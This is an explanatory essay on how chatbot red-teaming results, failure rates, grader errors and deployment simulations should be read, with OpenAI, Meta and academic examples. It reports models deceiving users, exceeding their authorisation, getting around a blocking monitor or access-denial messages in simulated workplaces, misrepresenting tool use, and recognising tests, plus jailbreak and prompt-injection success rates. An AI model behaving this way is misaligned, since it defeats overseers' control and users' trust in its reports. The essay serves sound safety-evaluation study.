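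OpenAI's own test and an outside test both found that Astra was an improvement, but OpenAI's test made the remaining problem look smaller. In OpenAI's test of instructions hidden in outside material, Astra resisted 99.79% of the time. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its own competitions and allowed 15 attempts at each scenario. It estimated that at least one attempt would succeed in 8.5% of cases, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The extra attempts explain part of the gap between the two tests. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the attacks and scenarios.

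### A model that OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways, such as being less lazy, but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on telling users what work it had done (Geo News, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*, 2026, carrying a Reuters report). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

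These are results of alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its users and developer intend. Jain's reasons concerned how the model behaves when it carries out work, not forbidden answers. The decision shows that internal tests can stop a launch, even of a flagship model a few weeks before its planned release. It does not show how many content policy violations would stop one.

Outsiders also have difficulty judging how bad the results were. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected comments from several researchers, who welcomed the halt. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but noted that the published information did not show how likely it was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such decisions,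 so that they do not rely on a company's voluntary process.

OpenAI handles the most serious risks through an internal process. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The more senior leaders who decide whether to launch can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decision.

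Barez also said that training a model to do better on the test where a problem appeared "does not necessarily address the underlying issue", and he wants evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests. His point applies to every repair described so far. OpenAI could presumably have trained GPT-6.1 Astra until it passed, but the model might still have exceeded its limits in a customer's office.

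### What a clean result shows

Suppose the company in the invented example has finished its repairs. Testers write 300 new requests for stories about young athletes and diets, and the chatbot produces no violating responses. This result does not prove that the fault is gone.

The testers can make a weaker claim, that the rate of violating responses to such requests is probably below about 1%, by the usual 95% standard. If a share *p* of these requests would draw a violating response, the chance of getting none in 300 independent tries is (1 − *p*)^300. For *p* = 1%, this is about 4.9%, so a clean result would be quite surprising, and more surprising at higher rates. For *p* = 0.5%, the chance is about 22%, so a clean result would not be unusual. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tries gives the approximate upper limit, so the company would need about 3,000 clean tries to bring it down to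 0.1%.

A rate just under 1% could still matter. If teenagers made a million requests of this kind, it would allow nearly 10,000 violating responses.

The calculation also assumes that the 300 requests are a fair sample of some larger group, and the limit applies only to that group. If the testers wrote 300 English stories about wrestlers and runners, the result provides very little evidence of how the chatbot would handle a poem, a request in Spanish, or a long conversation in which the user gradually becomes more distressed. If they took ten stories and changed the names, they have much less evidence than 300 independent tries would give. A grader that misses half of all violations would also raise the limit from about 1% to about 2%.

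In one of OpenAI's tests, a second model blocked an action by GPT-6 Astra in a simulated workplace. Astra never tried to get around the decision, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. In a similar test, the obstacle was a warning from the software environment, such as a message denying access. Astra tried to get around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The zero in the first test therefore doesn't show that Astra always respects a refusal.

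OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own results. When it updated Astra's system card six days after release, it expanded on the point that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also mentioned evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognises it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. More tries would not correct for that if the model recognised all of them as tests.

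### The charge of "security theater"

A sceptic may wonder what red teaming is for if finding a violation doesn't show how common the problem is and finding none doesn't show that it has gone. Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk comes close to "security theater", given how vaguely public documents define it. Security theater means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private.

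Part of their complaint is that follow-up is unclear. They proposed questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). The questions include which weakness the testers are looking for, how much access they have and what would count as success. If a developer published its answers, it would be much easier to tell a serious exercise from one done for show.

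Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether red teaming works, and respond by drawing on their work at Microsoft, where red teams imitate real attacks on complete systems. This approach gives good reason to expect red teaming to find real faults, but it does not show that a given company fixed them.

The figures from Meta and OpenAI are a better answer to the charge, because they show attacks becoming harder after repairs. A company that only wanted to look careful would have little reason to retest old attacks or to keep some attackers out of training. But both companies chose which figures to publish, and neither published enough for outsiders to repeat the work. The criticism is still fair when a company announces that it has red teamed a chatbot and reports nothing more.

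Majumdar and colleagues object that red teaming should begin before there is a finished product, and better follow-up would not answer that objection. In the example, their red team would have asked at the start whether a chatbot that writes stories for 15-year-olds was a good idea and what the chatbot must never do. By the time a tester finds the meal plan, the company has paid for the product and will naturally look for a repair that lets it launch.

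### What EU law requires

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, but regulators can also designate other models.

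Systemic risks are large-scale ones, such as serious threats to public health or safety. The Act does not require a company to test a chatbot against every rule in its own content policy, or set a failure rate above which a launch is illegal. A company could meet this duty with thorough tests on biological weapons and cyberattacks without discovering the wrestling story.

Companies have started to describe their procedures in these terms. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit both California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework uses "systemic" for risks under the EU Act and for catastrophic risks under the California law. It covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally.

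The duty to document adversarial testing may matter more than the duty to do it, because the large developers were already testing. The EU's AI Office can ask a provider for its technical documentation, which must describe the testing. The Office can therefore check for follow-up that the public cannot see, since the Act does not require the company to publish the results.

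## What a failure rate measures

The documentation a regulator asks for will often include a failure rate, the share of test prompts or attempts that drew a violating response. The Meta results that Axios published were also failure rates. A failure rate depends on the test as well as the chatbot. Perez and colleagues got a rate more than ten times as high from the same chatbot by training a more aggressive attacker.

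### The quantity behind the percentage

Chouldechova and colleagues compare a failure rate to the survival rate in a medical trial. Doctors count the survivors in a trial to learn what the treatment would do for other patients. Red teamers count the violating responses to their own prompts, and readers usually take the result to show how the chatbot would respond to other prompts. That only makes sense if somebody has specified which other prompts the rate is meant to cover, and under what circumstances.

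The paper therefore asks testers to specify three things, which together form a "probabilistic threat model":

- *s* is the true success criterion. It takes a request and the chatbot's answer, and gives 1 if the answer is a violation and 0 if it isn't. For a company's content policy, *s* is the verdict of an ideal expert who always applies the policy correctly.
- *D* is the distribution of harmful requests, meaning all the requests the testers might have sent and how likely each one was.
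- *C* is the conditions of the attack, such as how many attempts the attacker gets, what the attacker knows and which tricks are allowed.

Once the testers have fixed all three, there is a single true value to find, which the paper calls α. In the simplest case, where the attacker gets one attempt at each request, it is

α = Pr[*s*(*R*, *P*) = 1],

where *P* is a random request from *D* and *R* is the chatbot's answer under conditions *C*. In words, α is the probability that a request of this kind draws a violating response.

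Nobody can observe α directly. The testers have a list of *n* prompts and a grader, *J*, who also gives each answer a 1 or a 0. They add up the grader's verdicts and divide by *n*:

failure rate = [*J*(*R*₁, *P*₁) + … + *J*(*R*ₙ, *P*ₙ)] / *n*.

The failure rate is an estimate of α, and it can be wrong in several ways. With a small sample, it can be far off by chance. If 20 of 100 prompts draw a violating response, the usual 95% interval for α runs from about 13% to 29%. More prompts would narrow the interval, but they would not fix the errors that arise if the grader misreads the policy or if the prompts poorly represent the requests the testers care about. Chouldechova and colleagues are mainly concerned with these two kinds of error.

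In the invented case of the wrestling story, *s* would be the company's clarified rule that a story for a minor can't contain usable diet instructions. *D* might be story requests about food and sport, and *C* would include the user's age, listed on the account as 15. If the testers used an account with no age, or asked for recipes instead of stories, they would estimate a different α. A chatbot has a failure rate only for a particular choice of *s*, *D* and *C*, so neither value would be its one true failure rate.

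A precise definition of failure can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a tester could count any answer containing the word "hibiscus" as a failure. Everybody would agree on the count, but it would have nothing to do with safety.

Poorly chosen prompts are a more realistic problem. The test set with the ten doubtful prompts about political campaigning also had a category for adult content. One supposedly harmful prompt there asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how the subscription model of adult websites works. Chu and colleagues, who wrote the set, sent the prompts without any trick and reported failure rates of 80% to 94% in some categories, including adult content. But a helpful answer to these questions does not seem to break the providers' policies on any reasonable reading, so the models may have been answering questions they were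 allowed to answer.

### When two rates can be compared

People mostly use failure rates to make comparisons, such as between two chatbots or two versions of the same chatbot. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, means that the two underlying values of α are worth comparing. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, means that each reported rate accurately measures its own α.

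Chouldechova and colleagues found a case similar to the survival example in the research literature. Huang and colleagues (2023) had compared two ways of breaking a version of Llama 2. Their own method, which varied the settings that control how the model picks its words, had a failure rate of 89%. The rival method, which adds a string of odd characters to the request, had a failure rate of 31%. However, Huang and colleagues generated 392 answers to each request with their own method and picked the one that looked worst, while they generated only one answer with the rival method. If a request has even a 1% chance of drawing a violating response each time, the chance of getting at least one in 392 tries is about 98%. Huang and colleagues' method may well be better, but comparing these two rates can't establish that.

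The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of harm. If a chatbot fails on 40% of prompts about crime and 20% of prompts about hate speech, the people who wrote the prompts may just have written harder ones about crime, so the gap doesn't show that the chatbot is weaker on crime. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. They make an exception when both sets of prompts are samples of what real users ask, since the difference then describes real use.

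Two tests can use identical procedures and still not satisfy the two conditions. If a developer has trained its newest model on the questions in a benchmark, the old and new scores no longer measure the same thing. Identical procedures aren't always necessary, either. A test for toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but the results can be comparable if both versions use the same definition of toxic speech.

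### Asking again

The same chatbot can correctly be given very different failure rates, depending on how many times testers send each request. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of producing a bad answer, the probability of at least one bad answer in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For *p* = 1% and *K* = 100, this is about 63%. Testers with 100 such requests should therefore expect about one failure if they send each request once, but about 63 if they send each request 100 times and count it as a failure when any of the answers is bad.

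Readers often can't tell which kind of rate they are looking at. Srivastava and colleagues define the rate as the share of all inputs that drew a bad answer. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that papers on jailbreaks usually count the share of goals the attacker achieved, however many attempts that took. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds, because it is about attacks that work reliably.

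A failure rate depends heavily on how failures are counted. Suppose a tester sends each of ten requests ten times. Two requests draw a violating response every time, three draw one twice, and five never do. Then 26% of the responses are violations, 50% of the requests draw at least one violation, and 20% draw one every time.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how repetition had affected Huang and colleagues' results. Using two sizes of Llama 2 and the same 100 harmful requests, they generated 49 answers to each request under each of 49 combinations of settings. The most important setting was temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

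The failure rate for single answers stayed at around 20% under nearly all the settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. When a request counted as a failure if any of its 49 answers was bad, the rate climbed as the temperature rose. Huang and colleagues had concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable. The new results suggest that most of the increase came from making many attempts at settings that produce more random answers.

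This happens because a higher temperature spreads the risk across more requests. Some requests that had usually worked became less likely to work, and some that had almost never worked gained a small chance of working. The average barely changed, but a small chance per attempt becomes a large one over 49 attempts. A request whose failure rate rises from 0% to 2% per attempt now has a 63% chance of at least one failure in 49 attempts, while a request that falls from 100% to 60% is still almost certain to fail at least once.

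Repeating a plain request can make an elaborate attack look unnecessary. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 attempts per request. The best method broke Llama 2's smallest chat model on 88% of requests, and many of the others were below 60%. As a baseline, they sent each request once with no jailbreak, and the model failed on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each at a very high temperature and got 83%. They used a different grader, so the 83% and 88% aren't exactly comparable, but a fair baseline for a method with 50 attempts should clearly get 50 attempts too.

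The temperature in that experiment was higher than most products would use. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the same small Llama 2 model at an ordinary default temperature. The model gave no violating responses to 50 plain harmful requests when it answered each one once. When it answered each one 100 times, half of the requests drew at least one violating response according to a grader model, and about 42% did according to an informal check by hand. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers rare without ruling them out. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots, but the reasoning applies to any chatbot whose answers to the same request vary.

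The formula assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed. Suppose again that 1% of single attempts succeed across 100 requests, and that each request is now tried 100 times. If every request has a 1% chance, about 63 of them will succeed at least once. If ten requests have a 10% chance and the rest have none, about ten will. If one request always works and the others never do, exactly one will. A tester therefore can't predict the result of many attempts from the single-attempt rate alone. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) first estimates how the chance of success varies between requests, then uses that estimate to make the prediction.

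It is still reasonable to count repeated attempts, because a determined attacker can try 100 times. A rate over 100 attempts describes the danger from such a person reasonably well, but it poorly describes the danger to a teenager who asks once. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing the rate at several numbers of attempts, and OpenAI does so for its tests of GPT-6 Astra in longer conversations.

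### Mistakes by the grader

Large tests nearly always rely on an automated grader, and its mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers violate the policy, and the grader catches 90% of the violations but also flags 10% of the acceptable answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 45 of the 50 violations and 95 of the 950 acceptable answers. The measured failure rate is 14%, nearly three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the flagged answers are acceptable.

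In general, the expected rate is

(share of violations caught × α) + (share of acceptable answers wrongly flagged × (1 − α)).

With this grader, a chatbot that never broke the policy would still get a failure rate of 10%. The grader's errors can also make the measured rate too low. If 80% of the answers were violations, the measured rate would be 74%, because the violations the grader missed would outnumber the acceptable answers it wrongly flagged.

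If the testers know the grader's error rates, they can calculate α from the measured rate, but the result is sensitive to those error rates. A tester who measured 14% and believed the grader wrongly flags only 5% of acceptable answers would calculate a true rate of about 10.6%, more than double the correct figure.

The grader's error rates also vary from one chatbot to another, which can make a comparison misleading even when the grader looks equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two chatbots that each truly fail half the time, and a grader that judges about 80% of each chatbot's answers correctly. If the grader catches 76% of the first chatbot's violations and wrongly flags 16% of its acceptable answers, the measured failure rate is 46%. If those figures are 90% and 30% for the second chatbot, its measured rate is 60%. The second chatbot would look less safe only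 because the grader makes different errors on its answers.

In one reported case, the choice of grader changed which of two models appeared more vulnerable to an attack. According to a grader that followed fixed rules, the attack worked on 24% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT did the grading, the figures were 64% and 36%.

Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger gap. They translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, sent them to three small models, and translated the answers back into English. One grader counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success for the attacker. It gave this attack a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight attacks in the study. Another grader, a language model that checked whether answers were specific and convincing, gave it 2.7%, the lowest. The researchers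 examined 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 merely repeated the request in English. The model had apparently translated the request instead of answering it. Nguyen and colleagues had not checked the second grader against independent human labels, but it's hard to see how a restated request could be a harmful answer.

Automated graders may be especially unreliable on the strange outputs that attacks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four of them with 6,642 human labels and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance. They would probably do better on a whole test, because the human labellers saw only answers that another automated grader had already flagged, which excluded nearly all the easily graded plain refusals. However, the flagged answers are the ones counted as failures in a failure rate.

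Grading mistakes also build up with repetition, by the same formula as before. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers at random, and testers count a request as a failure when any of 100 answers is flagged, they will report a failure rate of about 63% for a chatbot that never violated its policy. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of any attack according to the automated grader, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for wrong flags. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers to a request before counting the attack as successful.

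Developers also have trouble grading answers against their own policies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a score of 0.868 on a test about hate, which is a failure rate of 13.2%, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A footnote explains that the low score came from requests to translate text containing forbidden content, which "do not in fact violate our policies". The grader had wrongly counted those answers as failures, so the higher rate doesn't show that the new model is more likely to produce hateful content.

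OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since a translator who renders a hateful speech into English isn't endorsing it. It would be more useful with a corrected score, which OpenAI didn't give. A company that checks its grader after a bad result also runs some risk of bias, because grading mistakes that make a new model look good are less likely to prompt an investigation.

### Prompts that beat an older model

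The last distortion comes from how testers choose their prompts. The natural way to build a difficult test is to collect prompts that have already made an existing model fail, but this puts that model at a disadvantage in comparisons with other models.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate prompts. An old model always fails on 100 of them, and a new model also always fails on 100, but only 20 prompts are in both groups. The models are equally weak. If the developer builds its test from the 100 prompts the old model fails on, the old model will have a failure rate of 100% and the new one 20%. A test built from the prompts the new model fails on would reverse the two rates.

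OpenAI describes an effect of this kind in the results for its fixed set of jailbreak prompts. GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI writes that "this is expected" because the attackers had instructions to break earlier models. It adds that the older models' results don't represent how they perform on real traffic. The warning is fair, but it also makes Astra's lead less impressive. Some of the gap presumably reflects better training, but some would have appeared even if Astra were no more robust than its predecessors, and the published rates don't show how much of the gap comes from each.

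A test set made of prompts that worked once will also include some that worked by luck. A prompt with a 10% chance of working will occasionally succeed when testers first try it and be added to the set. It will probably fail the next time, even if nobody has changed the model. This slightly weakens Meta's evidence from rerunning old attacks on new versions of Llama 2, because the old versions would probably also have rejected some of those prompts on a second try. Testers can correct for this by rerunning the prompts on the old model as well as the new one.

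Some test results can be more convincing when we know which way the choice of test cases biases them. OpenAI's standard safety tests use difficult conversations from real traffic, chosen from cases where its existing models were not yet responding well, which should tend to make later models look better. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports failure rates for gory content of 16.9% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, 29.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 40.0% and 41.5% for the two smaller GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI acknowledges that gore was an exception to the otherwise similar results. The choice of conversations is unlikely to explain why the newer models did worse.

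### What a failure rate can support

Even a badly designed test can show that a fault exists. A chatbot that gives a 15-year-old a starvation diet once has that fault, no matter how the tester chose the prompt or how many attempts it took. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism because it doesn't depend on a rate. Somebody still has to read the answer, since an automated flag may be a mistake, and the proof applies only to the version the testers attacked.

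Comparing failure rates before and after a repair can also show whether it helped on that test. The choice of prompts matters less here because both versions get the same ones, provided that the developer didn't train the new version on them. But the testers have to run both versions again, with the same number of attempts, the same settings and the same grader. The effect also has to be large enough to detect. With the imperfect grader described above, a repair that cut true violations from 5% to 2.5% would lower the measured rate only from 14% to 12%, and with 500 prompts a difference of that size could easily be chance. The developer would do better to have people check the flagged answers.

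Tests with the same name may differ. Between April and July 2026, GPT-5.5's published failure rate on OpenAI's standard self-harm test rose from 4.1% to 8.3%, and its rate on violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% to 6.0%. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that its figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models. It advises readers not to compare scores directly across system cards.

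Even scores in the same table may not be comparable. In July, OpenAI merged its hate and harassment tests into one, on which GPT-5.5 scored a perfect 1.000. The scores reported for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on the merged test matched their earlier scores for hate alone to three decimal places, although all three had done much worse on harassment. OpenAI doesn't explain this, but it most likely copied the older models' scores from the previous card and ran the merged test only on the newer models. If so, the table doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 was better than GPT-5.4 on hate, because the two models were given different tests.

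SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a better example of a before-and-after comparison. SecureBio, an outside organisation that assesses biological risks from AI, got access to the model about three weeks before its launch in November. In one test, it asked the model for help with evading biological screening. With OpenAI's external filters turned off, an early variant rarely refused. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the same test. The change is far too large to put down to chance, but it doesn't show how the new variant would handle requests unlike those in the test.

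Every variant with the full production safeguards had refused these requests from the start. If SecureBio had tested only the complete product, it would have measured a failure rate of zero before and after the repair and missed the weakness in the underlying model.

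## How often violations occur in ordinary use

Prevalence is the share of a chatbot's responses in ordinary use that violate its content policy. It depends partly on how the chatbot handles each kind of request, which a red team can measure. It also depends on how often people make each kind of request, which a red team can't learn from its own conversations. A red team's failure rate, whether zero or 60%, therefore doesn't measure prevalence.

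### The arithmetic of prevalence

Suppose a developer sorts every message to its chatbot into one of *k* kinds. Then

prevalence = (*w*₁ × *f*₁) + (*w*₂ × *f*₂) + … + (*w*ₖ × *f*ₖ),

where each *w* is the share of all messages that belong to a kind, and each *f* is the share of those messages that draw a violating response.

An invented example needs only two kinds. One message in 2,000 is a harmful request, and the chatbot fails on 60% of those. It also fails on 0.001% of everything else, perhaps by insulting somebody who wanted help with an essay. Its prevalence is

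(0.05% × 60%) + (99.95% × 0.001%) ≈ 0.031%.

A red team that sent a fair sample of the harmful requests would report a failure rate of 60%, nearly 2,000 times the prevalence, and both figures would be correct. Even at the lower rate, 100 million messages would produce about 31,000 violating responses, roughly 30,000 to harmful requests and 1,000 to ordinary ones.

The prevalence of violations can change even if the chatbot doesn't. If the developer halved the failure rate on harmful requests to 30%, prevalence would fall to about 0.016%. It would fall by the same amount if the chatbot stayed the same but half as many people sent harmful requests. A fall in prevalence is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot has become safer, unless the developer knows that the mix of requests hasn't changed.

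The chatbot can also get much worse without changing the red team's result. If the failure rate on ordinary messages rose from 0.001% to 0.03%, the chatbot would give about 29,000 more violating responses in every 100 million messages, and prevalence would nearly double. The red team would still report 60%, because it sends only harmful requests. Testers who sent ordinary messages would have to read over 3,000 answers, on average, to find one violation.

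Prevalence per message doesn't show how many people are affected. The 31,000 violating responses could go to 31,000 different people, or to 500 people who each received 62. Prevalence also averages over people whose risks differ widely. Someone who sends one of the harmful requests has a 60% chance of getting a violating response, however rare such requests are.

### Two figures for harassment

OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reports a failure rate of 17.8% on challenging prompts about harassment. OpenAI also estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns with the model, or one in 1,800, would contain a response that its grader marked as potentially violating the harassment policy. The failure rate is more than 300 times the estimated prevalence.

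The figures are compatible because they describe different conversations. OpenAI chose difficult prompts for its standard safety tests, but it based the prevalence estimate on conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, most of which presumably had nothing to do with harassment.

The two figures also limit how common the difficult cases can be. If a share *w* of all turns were as hard as the test prompts, those turns alone would contribute *w* × 17.8% to the prevalence. That contribution can't exceed 0.056%, so *w* is at most about 0.3%, or one turn in 320. This limit is only as reliable as the estimate it comes from.

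Neither figure accounts for system-level safeguards. OpenAI explained in July that it runs the challenging prompts without these safeguards to make sure the model's own behaviour is good enough. It also expects the rate in the actual product to be lower than the prevalence estimate. If filters stopped half of the violating responses, users would see violations in about 0.028% of turns, but the estimate does not measure what share the filters actually stop.

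The 0.056% figure warrants caution. A grader that wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in 2,000 could account for most of it. The figure is also a forecast that OpenAI made before release, using a method it called "still experimental" and sometimes significantly biased.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI published a detailed test of this method in June 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call it deployment simulation. They take real conversations between users and a released model, pick a user message at random and delete everything after it. The unreleased model then writes the next response.

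A grader model checks each new response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern forbidden content or the treatment of vulnerable users, and most of the others are forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task. The researchers use the share of responses showing each kind to forecast how often it will occur after the new model's release. They then apply the same grader to real conversations with the released model to see how close the forecast was.

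The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information automatically removed. The conversations were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The study replayed the openings of some conversations and used others to measure how often each model misbehaved in actual use.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were a real test of prediction, since Williams and colleagues made the others after the fact. They registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts in March, before the model's release. In April they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts, still without having looked at the real rates. They later found two mistakes in their analysis. The published results include the corrections, which made the method look less impressive.

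The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler ways of forecasting. One was to use the results on OpenAI's challenging prompts. The other was to assume that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation did best at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in seven.

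The gap between the simulation and the challenging prompts comes partly from extremism, which accounts for three of the prompts' six misses. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven. It is still fair to count the misses, because a test that every model passes can't show a developer that the problem is growing. When Williams and colleagues included smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

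Forecasting the actual rates was harder. To estimate a rate from the challenging prompts, the researchers compared earlier models' scores on those prompts with the models' real violation rates, then applied that relationship to GPT-5.4. The table gives their results, in violating responses per 100,000, for the nine kinds of content that both methods covered.

| Kind of content | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast from challenging prompts | GPT-5.4, forecast from simulation | GPT-5.4, real rate |
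|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
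| Extremism | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation predicted the real violation rate more accurately than the challenging prompts did for six of the nine subjects. Its advantage was largest for non-violent wrongdoing, such as fraud. GPT-5.4 had passed every challenging prompt on that subject, so the forecast based on those prompts was only 0.7 violations per 100,000, while the real rate was 11.4.

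However, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. It came closer than the old model's rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in eight of the 11 cases where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where they changed less. Large changes matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model, but the developer finds out which rates have changed a lot only after the release, so it can't know in advance which forecasts to trust.

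The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour. This high correlation mostly shows that the simulation can distinguish common problems from rare ones. Harassment was far more common than extremism in every model, so simply repeating the old rates would probably produce a high correlation too. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a more useful figure, a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

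Some errors were much larger. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Eight of the 11 forecasts for content and vulnerable users were too low. For instance, encouraging emotional dependence on the chatbot was three times as common as predicted.

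To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The fault rates in the replay should have matched the real ones, but some were far off, so the replay must have differed from the real product. The researchers estimate that a perfectly realistic replay would have reduced the largest error to about 2.5-fold. They think better engineering can probably solve this problem.

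The measured harassment figures for GPT-5.4 support the comparison in the GPT-5.5 card. GPT-5.4 failed on 21.0% of the challenging prompts, while its measured prevalence was about 0.063%, again a difference of more than 300-fold. The simulation had forecast only 0.037%, which was less accurate than the forecast from either of the simpler methods. If the GPT-5.5 forecast was too low by the same factor, the real prevalence was nearly 0.1%, still more than 180 times lower than the failure rate on challenging prompts.

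Nobody has published a fair check of the GPT-5.5 forecast. In July, OpenAI said it had changed the simulation so much that the model's real rates were not comparable with the earlier estimates. It forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 56 for GPT-5.5 with the old simulation. Most of that drop must come from the change in method, because when OpenAI simulated both models with the new method, the only significant changes were in sexual content and mental health.

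OpenAI reported a smaller error for the new simulation. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, estimates for forbidden content were typically off by a factor of 1.2. This shows that the replay has become more realistic, but it doesn't test whether the method can predict how a new model will behave with future users.

### What the simulation can miss

All of this evidence comes from one developer, which supplied the model, the conversations and the grader. Williams and colleagues also used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from software that uses the models outside ChatGPT. People with something to hide may well prefer Temporary Chats or refuse to share their data, so violations could be more common in the excluded conversations.

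The simulation replaces only one response at a time, so it can't show how a user would react to the new model or whether the new model would gradually lead a conversation somewhere dangerous. The researchers simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts. That result may hold on average but not for the long, emotional conversations that worry people most.

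Old conversations may also be a poor guide to new ones, because people use a chatbot differently during a major news event or when it gains a new feature. Misbehaviour rates varied from week to week even with the same model, and for a typical fault this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of it. A prevalence figure therefore describes a particular period as well as a particular model.

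OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million would miss it about 90% of the time, yet it would happen about ten times in 100 million conversations. OpenAI therefore describes the simulation as a complement to red teaming, in which testers can look for rare and severe failures directly.

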